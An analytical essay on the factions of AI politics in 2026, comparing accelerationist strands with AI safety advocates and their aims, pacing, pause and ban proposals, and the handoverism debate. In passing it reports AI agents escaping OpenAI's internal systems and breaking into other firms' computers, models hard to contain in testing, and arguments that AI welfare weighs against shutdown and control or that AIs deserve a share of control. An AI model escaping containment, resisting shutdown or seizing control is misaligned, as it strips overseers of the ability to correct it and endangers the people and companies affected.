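The fullest American case for racing China is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wanted the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence before the Chinese Communist Party, and he wanted laboratories to guard their weights as closely as military secrets. He expected the American government to take charge of the work within a few years. Aschenbrenner had worked on making superhuman AI controllable. He favours speed because he thinks it gives the more careful side time, and he hoped the US would gain a large enough lead to use part of it for safety. *d/acc* criticises his plan to win a decisive advantage and then make China accept limits on its computing power, because the plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated control.

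The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", also aims to beat China, but it encourages American developers to release open weights so that the rest of the world builds on American models. Accelerationists who want to beat China therefore disagree about whether the best models should be secret.

Firms and investors who want less regulation often say little about the long-term future. In December 2023, Horowitz wrote that his and Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), would support candidates who favoured an optimistic, technology-driven future and oppose those who wanted to choke off important technologies, regardless of their other positions. By 2025 the firm's main demand was federal preemption, meaning that federal law would override state AI laws. Leading the Future also seeks this.

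| Strand | End sought | AI replacing humans | Role of the state | Open weights | Policy demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Land | None beyond capital's own growth | Treats humans as a temporary host | Too slow to control events | No stated view | None |
| Srnicek and Williams | Less work and collective control of technology | Rejects discarding humans, but hopes to outgrow present bodily limits | Public planning | Predates the issue; hostile to monopolies on ideas | Popular control of media; stronger working-class organisation |
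| e/acc founders | More intelligence and energy use, on Earth and beyond | Acceptable, and for Verdon desirable | As small as possible | In favour | No detailed programme; opposes heavy regulation |
| Andreessen's manifesto | Abundance for many more people | Machines should serve people | Little regulation; strong national defence | In favour | No slowing of AI |
| d/acc | Safety and freedom without concentrated power | Opposed; prefers merging with AI | Limited, with emergency powers if needed | Mostly in favour | Liability; possibly a means of pausing AI hardware |
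| Racing China | A lasting American lead | Wants humans to stay in control | Large, as sponsor or director | Divided | Chip controls, secure laboratories, faster building of power plants and data centres |
| Firms and investors | Growth and profit, sometimes with wider hopes | Usually no stated view | One light national rulebook | Depends on the business | Federal preemption |

### Machine successors or human abundance

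The deepest moral disagreement in the table is over successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Beff Jezos writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. He describes himself as a post-humanist and says consciousness will have to move to non-biological forms to spread to the stars. Pandey told Dodds that machines replacing biological humans would be evolution rather than extinction.

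This view is older than e/acc. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children." In 2023, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who later shared the Turing Award, argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it.

The founding notes give two main arguments for it. One is that if all our ancestor species had feared being succeeded, we would not exist. That is true, but those species did not choose to be succeeded, and the benefit went to us, not to them. People deciding whether to build their own replacements are entitled to ask what will happen to them and their children.

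The other argument addresses the worry that a machine civilisation might have no inner experience, and so contain nobody for whom anything could go well. According to the notes, conscious intelligences would outcompete these "zombie" ones. The notes give very little evidence for this claim, and nobody knows whether consciousness helps a system acquire resources. If it doesn't, competition could fill the universe with very capable machines that feel nothing, which a successionist who values consciousness should regard as a disaster.

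Andreessen bases his hopes on a different idea of what AI is. In an essay of June 2023, he compared the fear that AI will come alive to the fear that a toaster will. His manifesto takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but reverses its meaning, insisting that the machine works for us. Verdon thinks that machines may inherit the future and that this would be fine, while Andreessen thinks that they can't want anything, so the question of succession doesn't come up. Both conclude that governments should leave AI developers alone, which is probably why their disagreement has caused little trouble. The disagreement would matter a great deal if legislators proposed to let AI systems own property, or to require that humans keep control of companies run by AI.

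In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin argues that human abundance may not last without deliberate effort. He considers friendly fictional futures, such as Iain Banks's Culture novels, and finds that the humans in them are in effect the pets of superintelligent machines. He thinks futures in which people still give the orders are unstable, because a civilisation that let machines decide would outcompete one that insisted on human control. If he is right, someone who wants only cheap goods and longer lives could bring about succession without favouring it.

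Buterin proposes that people merge with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by uploading their minds. That future might also contain no biological humans, but unlike Verdon, Buterin wants existing people to go through the change themselves and keep their power to act.

Successionists need not be accelerationists. Daniel Faggella, a writer who wants humanity to create a "worthy successor", has also called for international governance of advanced AI because he thinks a race between companies is likely to produce an unworthy one. Andreessen wants faster development but is not a successionist. So if someone wants AI sooner, we still can't infer much about whether they want humanity to survive.

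### Free markets or national competition

Accelerationists also disagree about who should develop AI. The e/acc founders distrust any authority that picks a direction for society, while Aschenbrenner expected AI development to end up in a government project with military security. The founders' theory implies that such a project would suppress variety and eventually fall behind. Aschenbrenner would answer that a start-up can't protect its secrets from a foreign intelligence service, and that whoever steals them benefits from the competition without doing the work.

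Andreessen opposes regulation because he believes in markets, but in his June 2023 essay he also called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. These positions are compatible if beating China only requires the government to stand aside, but they conflict if it requires restrictions, such as limits on selling advanced chips to China or on using Chinese models. Buterin saw a related problem in e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology, which seemed to him to assume that America will always be one of the good guys.

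Moonshot AI released the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. In 虎嗅网's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), an interview on a Chinese business site, the legal scholar Zheng Ge described how the model divided Americans. AI shares lost about $470 billion in three days. Hawks in Washington wanted sanctions, while others doubted that controls would work. More than 70 companies signed a letter against banning Chinese open models, but Anthropic did not. According to the site, an OpenAI strategy executive had suggested that the government's best approach was to create a lot of regulatory risk around such models so that American firms would avoid them.

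Zheng concludes that closed laboratories use security as a pretext to protect their high prices from a free competitor. The companies' interests fit this, since firms that build products on top of models want them cheap and firms that sell access to models don't. But a firm's interest in a conclusion doesn't show that its stated reason is insincere, and officials who sell no models also worried about China. The episode is better evidence that a firm's opposition to one kind of regulation is a poor guide to its view of another. OpenAI's president funds the largest campaign against state AI laws, yet one of the company's executives recommended regulatory uncertainty when the competitor was Chinese.

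### From memes to political organisations

Early observers had trouble finding an e/acc organisation. Malcolm Collins, a leader of the pronatalist movement, which encourages people to have more children, went looking for allies and told Dodds in early 2024: "They don’t seem to have conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that." This was a slight overstatement, since Dodds herself mentions a gathering of about 65 people, including well-known founders and investors, and a club night that drew hundreds. Verdon's computing company, Extropic, co-sponsored the party, and there was a merchandise shop. These were signs of a social scene, but none of them gave supporters a way to agree on a demand.

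Dodds found that supporters cared much more about what they opposed than about agreeing with one another. The New Atlantis reached a similar conclusion about e/acc's aims. Its account suggests that a programme seemed unnecessary because the ideology was meant to restore engineers' morale, which did not require a position on any bill. Verdon thought large technology companies had taught their engineers to be ashamed of their work, and he wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes".

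By late 2026 there was far more organisation, though most of it did not grow out of e/acc. The largest body is the Leading the Future network, founded in August 2025. D/acc also gained some institutions of its own. Its supporters held a full day of talks at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, in late 2024, and the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies working on defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours.

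Some of Leading the Future's funders sympathise with e/acc. Andreessen put its name in his profile, and on 1 January 2026 his firm reissued a conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto. Another backer, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, interviewed Verdon on his podcast and called e/acc "the antidote" to movements that spread distrust of technology. But Lonsdale praised it as a way to inspire a cultural and technological renaissance in the West, which is very different from handing civilisation over to machines.

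Brockman is a worse fit for e/acc. In May 2023 he, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever wrote for OpenAI that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most powerful AI projects, which is close to the opposite of what e/acc wants. He may have changed his mind since, or he may think such a body is compatible with stopping each state from writing its own rules. Either way, his donations are evidence that he wants preemption, not that he accepts Verdon's philosophy.

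Andreessen Horowitz also publishes people who disagree with it. Its cryptocurrency podcast broadcast *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (a16z crypto), a debate between the founders of d/acc and e/acc, and the firm published *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), a conversation about the dangers of relying too much on AI. A network diagram would show a tie between Buterin and the firm in both cases, but not that they were arguing for different things.

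### The Tech Right and the MAGA populists

In 2025, many people came to see accelerationism as a movement of the American right. Technology executives stood behind Donald Trump at his second inauguration, and several investors took jobs in his administration. Andreessen had moved towards Trump in 2024, partly because President Biden had proposed a minimum tax on billionaires, according to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

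Supporters of the new alliance tried to give it a common purpose. In February 2025, Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that technology and family life could support each other, for instance because technology could make education cheaper and working from home easier. A month later, Vice President JD Vance said at one of the firm's events that he belonged to both the techno-optimist and populist tribes. He argued that cheap foreign labour had discouraged innovation, so restricting it would please both groups.

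Not all the populists in Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement were persuaded. Steve Bannon had already attacked Elon Musk over visas for skilled foreign workers, which technology companies want and immigration restrictionists oppose. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, raised a more fundamental objection in September 2025, when he told a conservative conference that Americanism and the transhumanist revolution could not coexist. Populists like him see AI as a threat to working people's jobs, children's welfare and the special standing of human beings, and the investors promoting it as another elite.

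Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, declared the partnership between social conservatives and the technology industry over after one year. He complains that abortion pills became easier to get and online gambling grew, while the industry got what it wanted on AI. He thinks the collapse was inevitable because the two sides disagree about what a human being is, with social conservatives valuing limits that the industry wants to overcome.

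The disagreement is real, but Ehrett's evidence also fits a simpler explanation. Coalitions can survive deep differences while both partners benefit, and his examples mainly show that social conservatives were getting very little. Partners who shared a view of human nature might also have quarrelled over such a bargain. His account does explain why AI was harder to compromise on than taxes or government waste, because voters who think human limits are part of a good life won't agree to remove them in exchange for a share of the profits.

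"Tech Right" is a reasonable name for the investors and executives who joined Trump's coalition, but it doesn't suit accelerationism as a whole. Some of accelerationism's fiercest opponents are also on the right, and the label leaves out Srnicek and Williams and fits early e/acc badly. An informal Twitter poll reported by The New Atlantis found e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right, though it is weak evidence about supporters who didn't see it and it predates the investors' turn to Trump. Leading the Future funds sympathetic candidates from both parties.

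### What "accelerationist" names in late 2026

Accelerationists have different aims. Some want more intelligence in the universe, regardless of who or what has it. Some want people to live longer and richer lives, and others want an American victory or a good return on investment. Verdon could welcome an outcome that Buterin would consider a catastrophe.

Their demands also differ. Federal preemption comes closest to a shared demand, but Land has no interest in it, Aschenbrenner wants far more, and Srnicek and Williams would see it as helping the companies whose power they want to end. Buterin's proposed emergency cut in computing power would be the most drastic AI regulation ever adopted.

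The donors and staff of Leading the Future deliberately coordinate with one another, as do some investors, founders and officials who know one another well. This coordination does not include everyone called an accelerationist. The d/acc and e/acc founders mostly meet to debate, and left accelerationists have no evident working ties with venture capitalists.

The groups vary just as much in what they call themselves. E/acc supporters adopted their name enthusiastically, and d/acc supporters chose theirs partly to distinguish themselves from e/acc. Srnicek and Williams largely dropped the word "accelerationism" after their manifesto, and Leading the Future calls its candidates pro-innovation.

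On these answers, "accelerationist" is a category containing some smaller groups. The e/acc founders shared an outlook and an identity, but they were not a camp because they had no definite programme. Leading the Future has a programme and coordination, so it is at least a coalition. Whether it is also a camp depends on what its donors ultimately want, and their published views suggest different aims.

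## Sorting AI safety advocates by their aims and methods

People known as AI safety advocates include both staff at a company that trains some of the world's most powerful AI models and campaigners who want to stop that company from training them. Both groups say they are trying to prevent a disaster, but they disagree about how to prevent it and often about why it would be bad. People in the field also disagree about what counts as AI safety.

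### What counts as AI safety

AI safety, most simply defined, is work to prevent or reduce harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?*, a paper by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, suggests that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but argues that the field often talks and behaves as though it were false.

One conflict is over which harms count. A 2024 study that the two philosophers quote describes people in the field as interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". The Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, says it exists mainly because powerful AI with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. If preventing catastrophe defines the field, research on biased hiring software or leaks of private data is marginal to it, even though that research also aims to reduce harm.

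The other conflict is over methods. Some researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the risk. This definition would exclude a different set of work, such as a proposal to license models according to the computing power used to train them, because it doesn't use engineering methods. For the same reason, it would exclude the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, which is one of the arguments that first made people worry about extinction.

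Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the definitions by how well each explains why existing research belongs together and helps reduce harm. The simple definition best explains the grouping, because a philosophical argument about power-seeking machines and software that detects unusual inputs have little in common except the aim of preventing harm. It may also reduce harm, because the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and who advises governments. The definition still leaves out some research, such as work on whether a company's power is legitimate or on justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

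This is a good argument about how to organise research, but it doesn't help much in identifying political groups. Two researchers can both reduce harm without sharing a view on whether anyone should build superintelligence. The word "safety" is even less informative in politics. According to Gage, it means extinction risk to the AI safety faction, discrimination to AI ethicists and protecting children to MAGA populists, while the Tech Right hears it as a cover for rules that favour established companies. A candidate who promises "AI safety" may therefore not be concerned about extinction.

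### Building, pacing, pausing or banning

Even the advocates who worry mainly about catastrophe disagree about what to do. Anthropic's approach is to build the most powerful AI itself, carefully. In its constitution for Claude, a document on how its models should behave, the company calls this "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier, where they can study the most capable models and get the attention of lawmakers and competitors. The bet goes wrong if powerful AI was not coming anyway, or if one more strong competitor makes everyone else hurry.

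Safety advocates' opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard they think the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that the company looks great to people who think its methods can solve the problem, but that if the problem goes well beyond those methods, things look grim for everyone. He also thought a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

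Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since 2023, ties specified safeguards to specified levels of capability. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that in the autumn of 2026 the company warned investors it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It went ahead with its stock market flotation that month. Supporters can point out that Anthropic published a warning it might have preferred to keep from investors, while critics can ask what a company would have to find before it stopped.

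Coefficient Giving has funded safety work on a similar theory of influence. In 2017, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years. It said it expected the main benefits to come from "our partnership with OpenAI", more than from the money. It also funds technical research, policy work and training for newcomers to the field, much of it outside AI companies. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter on such funders, discusses the tension in advancing highly capable AI through leading laboratories as part of a safety effort.

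People who favour pacing want development to continue, but only as fast as safeguards improve. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes that well-behaved AI systems can monitor the others and stay ahead of them, so that no misaligned system becomes strong enough to endanger the world. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Barak thinks the current path leads quickly to a loss of control. Avoiding that would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has made the more modest request that governments receive reports on how much of AI development the companies have automated. Any regulator trying to enforce a cap would need that information.

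Pacing gained some unlikely supporters in September 2026, when chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Their calls came in the days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he thought AI could cause human extinction, according to *AISN #81*, an issue of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Such a call commits an executive to very little while competitors remain free to continue, but it makes it harder for the company's lobbyists to argue later that slowing down is unthinkable.

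PauseAI's proposed halt would put the burden of proof on developers. An early version of its proposal would have allowed general systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model from March 2023, only if their safety could be guaranteed. Every leading model of 2026 is far more powerful than GPT-4, and few engineers would guarantee the safety of anything so complex. A pause on those terms could last so long that it might differ little from a ban in practice.

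The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a ban. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue for MIRI's position that AI progress will not stop at the human level. They give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that went from knowing nothing about the game to beating the best players within days. They argue that a superintelligent system will very probably pursue goals, that present methods will very probably give it the wrong ones, and that a system more capable than humanity with the wrong goals would be lethal. They conclude that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

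Most other safety advocates disagree with MIRI at the step about wrong goals. Anthropic is betting that researchers can improve their methods by studying increasingly capable models, perhaps with those models' help. MIRI thinks the first serious failure may leave nobody to learn from it. Someone who accepts MIRI's whole argument will expect careful building to lead to the same outcome slightly later, but a reader who gives each step a moderate probability may prefer Anthropic's bet to leaving the frontier to less careful companies. Much of the dispute over remedies is therefore factual, and new evidence could in principle narrow it.

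In 2026, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's internal systems and broke into other companies' computers. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount these events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published a year after the book of the same name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (who posts as So8res). The incidents support the view that developers can lose control of their systems. They don't show whether a ban or pacing is better, because Barak also expects a loss of control on the current path.

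Under the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the book, nobody would be allowed to run a cluster of AI chips equivalent to more than about eight of the best from 2024 without international monitoring. They would also forbid publishing research that makes AI training more efficient, since better methods would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

| Strand | End sought | AI replacing humans | Role of the state | Open weights | Policy demand | Preferred pace |
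|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful building (Anthropic) | AI's benefits without catastrophe | Chief executive rejects giving AI control | Regulates leading developers | Keeps its best models closed | Federal rules for leading developers | Stay at the frontier, slowing if necessary |
| Pacing (Barak and others) | AI's benefits with humans in charge | Opposed | Monitors progress and might cap it | Hard to combine with a cap, since nobody can recall released weights | Reports on automated AI research; possibly a speed limit | No faster than safeguards improve |
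| Pausing (PauseAI) | No catastrophe, and democratic control | Opposed | Enforces a halt with other states | Opposed for dangerous models | International halt to the largest training runs | Stop now; resume when safe |
| Banning (MIRI) | Human survival | Expects it if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and wants to prevent it | Enforces a worldwide ban | Opposed | Treaty against superintelligence, with monitoring of chips | Stop, probably for decades |

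### Tegmark's two camps

In 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wrote that the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think competition, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B says "don't race" because its members think the race leads to tyranny, human disempowerment or extinction.

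Tegmark's evidence came mostly from who signed two public statements. In 2023, people from both camps signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2025, Tegmark's institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Tegmark says he invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign, and none did. He also says that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding standards like those for medicines.

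A refusal to sign the statement is weak evidence of which camp someone belongs to. Tegmark mentions an employee of a leading company who said he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career. Others may have objected to the wording, since the statement's terms are much vaguer than a law's could be. Tegmark responds that lawmakers can settle definitions once they have the will to act, as they did with laws against child pornography. That is a reasonable approach for a campaigner, but the vague wording means that two signatories may have endorsed quite different prohibitions.

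Tegmark's division also led to an argument about the size of each camp. One former effective altruist used it to conclude that most of the movement, or at least most of its money and influence, was in Camp A. Someone else replied with an informal poll of Effective Altruism Forum readers. Of 39 votes, 60% were for never building AGI, pausing now or pausing at some future threshold, and 5% were for accelerating in a safe American laboratory. Another 31% were for some other kind of regulation, and it is hard to say which of Tegmark's camps those voters belong to. The first writer answered that the voters included no large donors or representatives of the main funder. Both could be right, since most readers may favour a pause even if the large donors fund something else.

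Anthropic is the hardest case for him to classify. It builds frontier AI, which puts it in Camp A, but it is also the main funder of a campaign for binding rules on companies like itself. Personal ties also connect the two camps. Jaan Tallinn, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

Tegmark's division separates people who would stop short of superintelligence from people who are trying to build it. It is crude, but less so than the question he wanted to replace, which was whether someone is for or against AI. It works less well for people who want to build superintelligence eventually, but much more slowly.

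### Reasons for caution

People who agree on a remedy may have different moral reasons for it, and those reasons can affect how much delay they would accept. Longtermists give great weight to people in the far future, including everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that estimate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Someone who counted only people now alive would need a cut of about 0.75 percentage points to accept the same delay, as in the reply to Andreessen.

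Concern for people now alive can justify considerable caution. According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), many people in San Francisco's AI circles put the probability of human extinction at 10% or higher. If eight billion people face a 10% chance of being killed, the expected loss is 800 million lives, or about thirteen years of deaths at the present rate. A delay of several years could be justified, but only if it removed most of the danger. An advocate who reasons this way has to care about curing disease as well as preventing extinction, and might want to speed up AI development if the risk fell far enough.

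Other advocates care mainly about who will control the future. Ruxandra Teslo objects to futures in which everyone survives in comfort while an AI makes the important decisions. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Jack Despain Zhou reacts similarly to "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Zhou reads the essay as describing a world where machines do everything essential and look after people like kindly parents. Making AI benevolent would prevent extinction, but it wouldn't satisfy either writer and might even bring about the future they dislike. Their concern therefore supports limits even on AI that is safe in the usual sense.

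Concern for the welfare of AI systems is newer, and it can support either more caution or less. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges effective altruists to work on it, along with other neglected problems such as AI persuasion and the concentration of power among a few people. If AI systems can suffer, companies may be about to create suffering on an enormous scale, which is a reason to slow down. But most plans for controlling AI involve shutting systems off, rewriting their goals and watching everything they do, and concern for the systems' welfare makes these measures harder to justify.

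Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, takes the concern further than most safety advocates would. He thinks even AIs with goals unlike ours will probably be conscious and share many human concepts, so he would bring them into the legal system and grant them some control of the future. He compares them to human children, who also inherit the future without sharing their parents' exact values. The comparison omits that children take decades to grow up and never become so much more capable than their parents that the parents' survival depends on their goodwill. MIRI regards unaligned AIs having a share of control over the future as the disaster to be prevented.

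### Williams's charge against effective altruism

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, the magazine AI Frontiers published Connor Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism is too closely tied to the AI industry and too willing to let AI take charge of humanity's future. He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

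Safety advocates and their funders have ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies most of the foundation's money, was an early investor in the company. Anthropic's flotation valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Safety research has also moved into the companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI firms increasingly do work that universities might once have done. A researcher who calls for an end to frontier training may therefore be calling for a change that would eliminate a friend's job or their own.

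A conflict of interest gives outsiders reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgement has changed. The day before the flotation, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement on Anthropic's risk-taking, which later gathered more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The centre had earlier received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy, so at least one recipient of the foundation's money was willing to criticise the company. A harder test of Williams's charge is whether the foundation itself would fund a campaign to shut down frontier training.

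The moral half of the charge concerns what Williams calls handoverism, the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI control over its future. Unlike successionism, handover would leave humans alive. Teslo thinks successionism is uncommon but found support for handover alarmingly common among people working on AI. Her main example is the writer Scott Alexander. As she reads him, he would favour letting a godlike AI arrange the world as it sees fit, but only once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish this, and asks when the rest of humanity would get to consent.

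Nobody has good figures on how many safety advocates agree with Alexander. A later post, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Connor Williams, 2026), calls the view mainstream within effective altruism and cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Her estimate may be right, but she had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, so it probably reflects the people she happened to meet.

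Leading researchers and executives have rejected handover. Jan Leike, Anthropic's head of alignment research, denied that there was a silent consensus for it, and Barak said humans should keep control. Amodei also disavowed it in late November. Williams finds Amodei's denial hard to believe, because he thinks one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Critics also point to a 2023 Anthropic slide, quoted by Zhou, that described a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, and he doubts that the slide ever received full corporate approval.

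Mowshowitz thinks the companies have a different problem, because every plan he knows of for a world with superintelligence leads to handover, is unstable, or is even worse. The only alternative he sees is not to build it. Buterin also expects human control to be unstable. If they are right, Amodei can be entirely sincere and still lead a company whose work ends in handover. To answer Mowshowitz, someone would have to explain how people would keep authority over systems far more capable than they are, and why competitors would not gain by giving that authority up.

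It is also unclear how much the charge applies to AI safety as a whole. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* observes that AI safety has become a separate field with its own institutions, and that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruist ones on university campuses. Many of the people Williams wants to recruit as humanists may already be in that field.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a harsher accusation in the same magazine two months before Williams. In *Suicidal Compassion*, he warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it (Hendrycks, 2026). Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever experiences it, and a happy machine could in principle count for as much as a happy person. On this view, the longtermist case for caution is somewhat weaker, because human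 extinction would not leave the future empty if AIs can be the future generations.

A utilitarian can reply that extinction would still kill eight billion people, and that an AI that escaped human control might produce no happiness. These are good reasons for a utilitarian to be careful, but not to keep humans in charge permanently, as Hendrycks and Williams want. Successionism may therefore divide safety advocates as it divides accelerationists. A safety researcher who would welcome AI successors if they were happy agrees with Verdon that replacing humanity could be acceptable, though perhaps not about how soon to risk it. Hendrycks is closer to Andreessen on whether humanity should be replaced.

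### Whether to keep training

In November 2026 the argument over stopping reached staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen sources. The models were far more capable than anything on sale, and the companies had found them hard to contain even in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited set of customers, or stop training more powerful models.

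Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from criminals who might misuse it, but not from a model that breaks out during testing. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that reserved its best models for itself could also use them to build better ones while outsiders learned little about what it had. People who fear concentrated power might therefore prefer a careful public release, though those who fear engineered pandemics would not.

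The reporting doesn't show how many employees want training to stop. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than content ones. Even so, the debate counts against the idea that careful builders and people who want a halt are separate groups, because some of the people who want a halt work for the builders.

### Whether to fund partisan allies

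Safety advocates also disagree about political methods. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field developed around the idea that a small group of clever people could prevent disaster quietly, without public attention that might set off a race. By 2026, industry lobbyists and populist politicians were filling the gap this left. Public First supports candidates in both parties, but some advocates would go further and fund openly partisan groups.

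AI safety advocates often hear the objection that AI safety will become a cause of the left, and that Republicans will then oppose it on principle. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that popular issues don't work this way. President Trump's tariffs and his "occupation" of Minneapolis drew fierce partisan criticism, but he still backed down because the policies were unpopular. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders opposed a brand of surveillance camera, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed. The post also recommends funding groups on the right, since what matters is making AI risk a prominent issue with large audiences, and many of the largest are partisan.

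The examples are suggestive but hand-picked. Trump paused many of his tariffs in April 2025 after turmoil in the bond market, which probably worried him more than the Democrats did. Climate policy is a counterexample, and it shows that popularity doesn't reliably protect an issue once opposing it becomes a sign of party loyalty. The Republican candidate for president in 2008 supported a cap on carbon emissions, but his party turned firmly against such laws soon afterwards, even though many voters continued to support action on the climate.

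Staying out of party politics may not be possible either. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics call the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. But people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and the actor Whoopi Goldberg praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so fear of AI was not yet confined to one party.

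The best method depends partly on what an advocate wants. Someone seeking better testing standards needs officials to trust their advice, and a reputation for partisanship could destroy that trust. An advocate who wants a freeze on frontier development probably needs the president's support. The LessWrong post suggests that Trump may be the only person whose decision would be enough to bring about a freeze, and that persuading him to risk a fall in the stock market will take heavy political pressure.

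### Whether safety advocates form a camp

Most safety advocates share the aim of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI. This gives them more in common than accelerationists have, but almost nobody wants a catastrophe, and advocates agree less about what they hope to gain by avoiding one. Some want humans to remain in charge permanently, while others would accept or even welcome rule by a benevolent AI.

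Many of them do have similar expectations. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lists three views that many people working on AI and AI safety have come to share. They think AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. These are forecasts rather than goals, so someone who accepts all three could either found an AI company or campaign to shut AI companies down.

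AI safety advocates make conflicting demands. PauseAI and MIRI want governments to stop Anthropic's core work, and a federal law that Anthropic could support might override state laws that other advocates want to keep. Many advocates would accept stricter testing as a first step, which could hold a coalition together for a while. The coalition would come under strain when a model passed the tests and Anthropic wanted to release it.

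Some advocates coordinate their work. The Center for AI Safety recruited signatories for a statement, PauseAI's volunteers organise protests, and Coefficient Giving chooses which groups to support. But some organisations with the same funder disagree, and advocates also organise against one another, as in the Center for AI Safety's campaign against Anthropic.

AI safety advocates identify more strongly with their label than accelerationists do. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The newer name is easier to share because it commits people to a subject and not to a moral philosophy, and companies can easily adopt it too.

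AI safety advocates differ in their demands, so as of late 2026 they form a category, with PauseAI as one of the smaller camps inside it. The category has more internal structure than "accelerationist" does. Many of its members know one another, share funders and see themselves as part of a common effort. AI safety may well be a social movement by Diani's definition, which allows for fierce quarrels between factions, but a legislator still can't tell from the name whether an advocate wants a testing standard or a worldwide ban.

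## Measuring agreement and ties with surveys and network data

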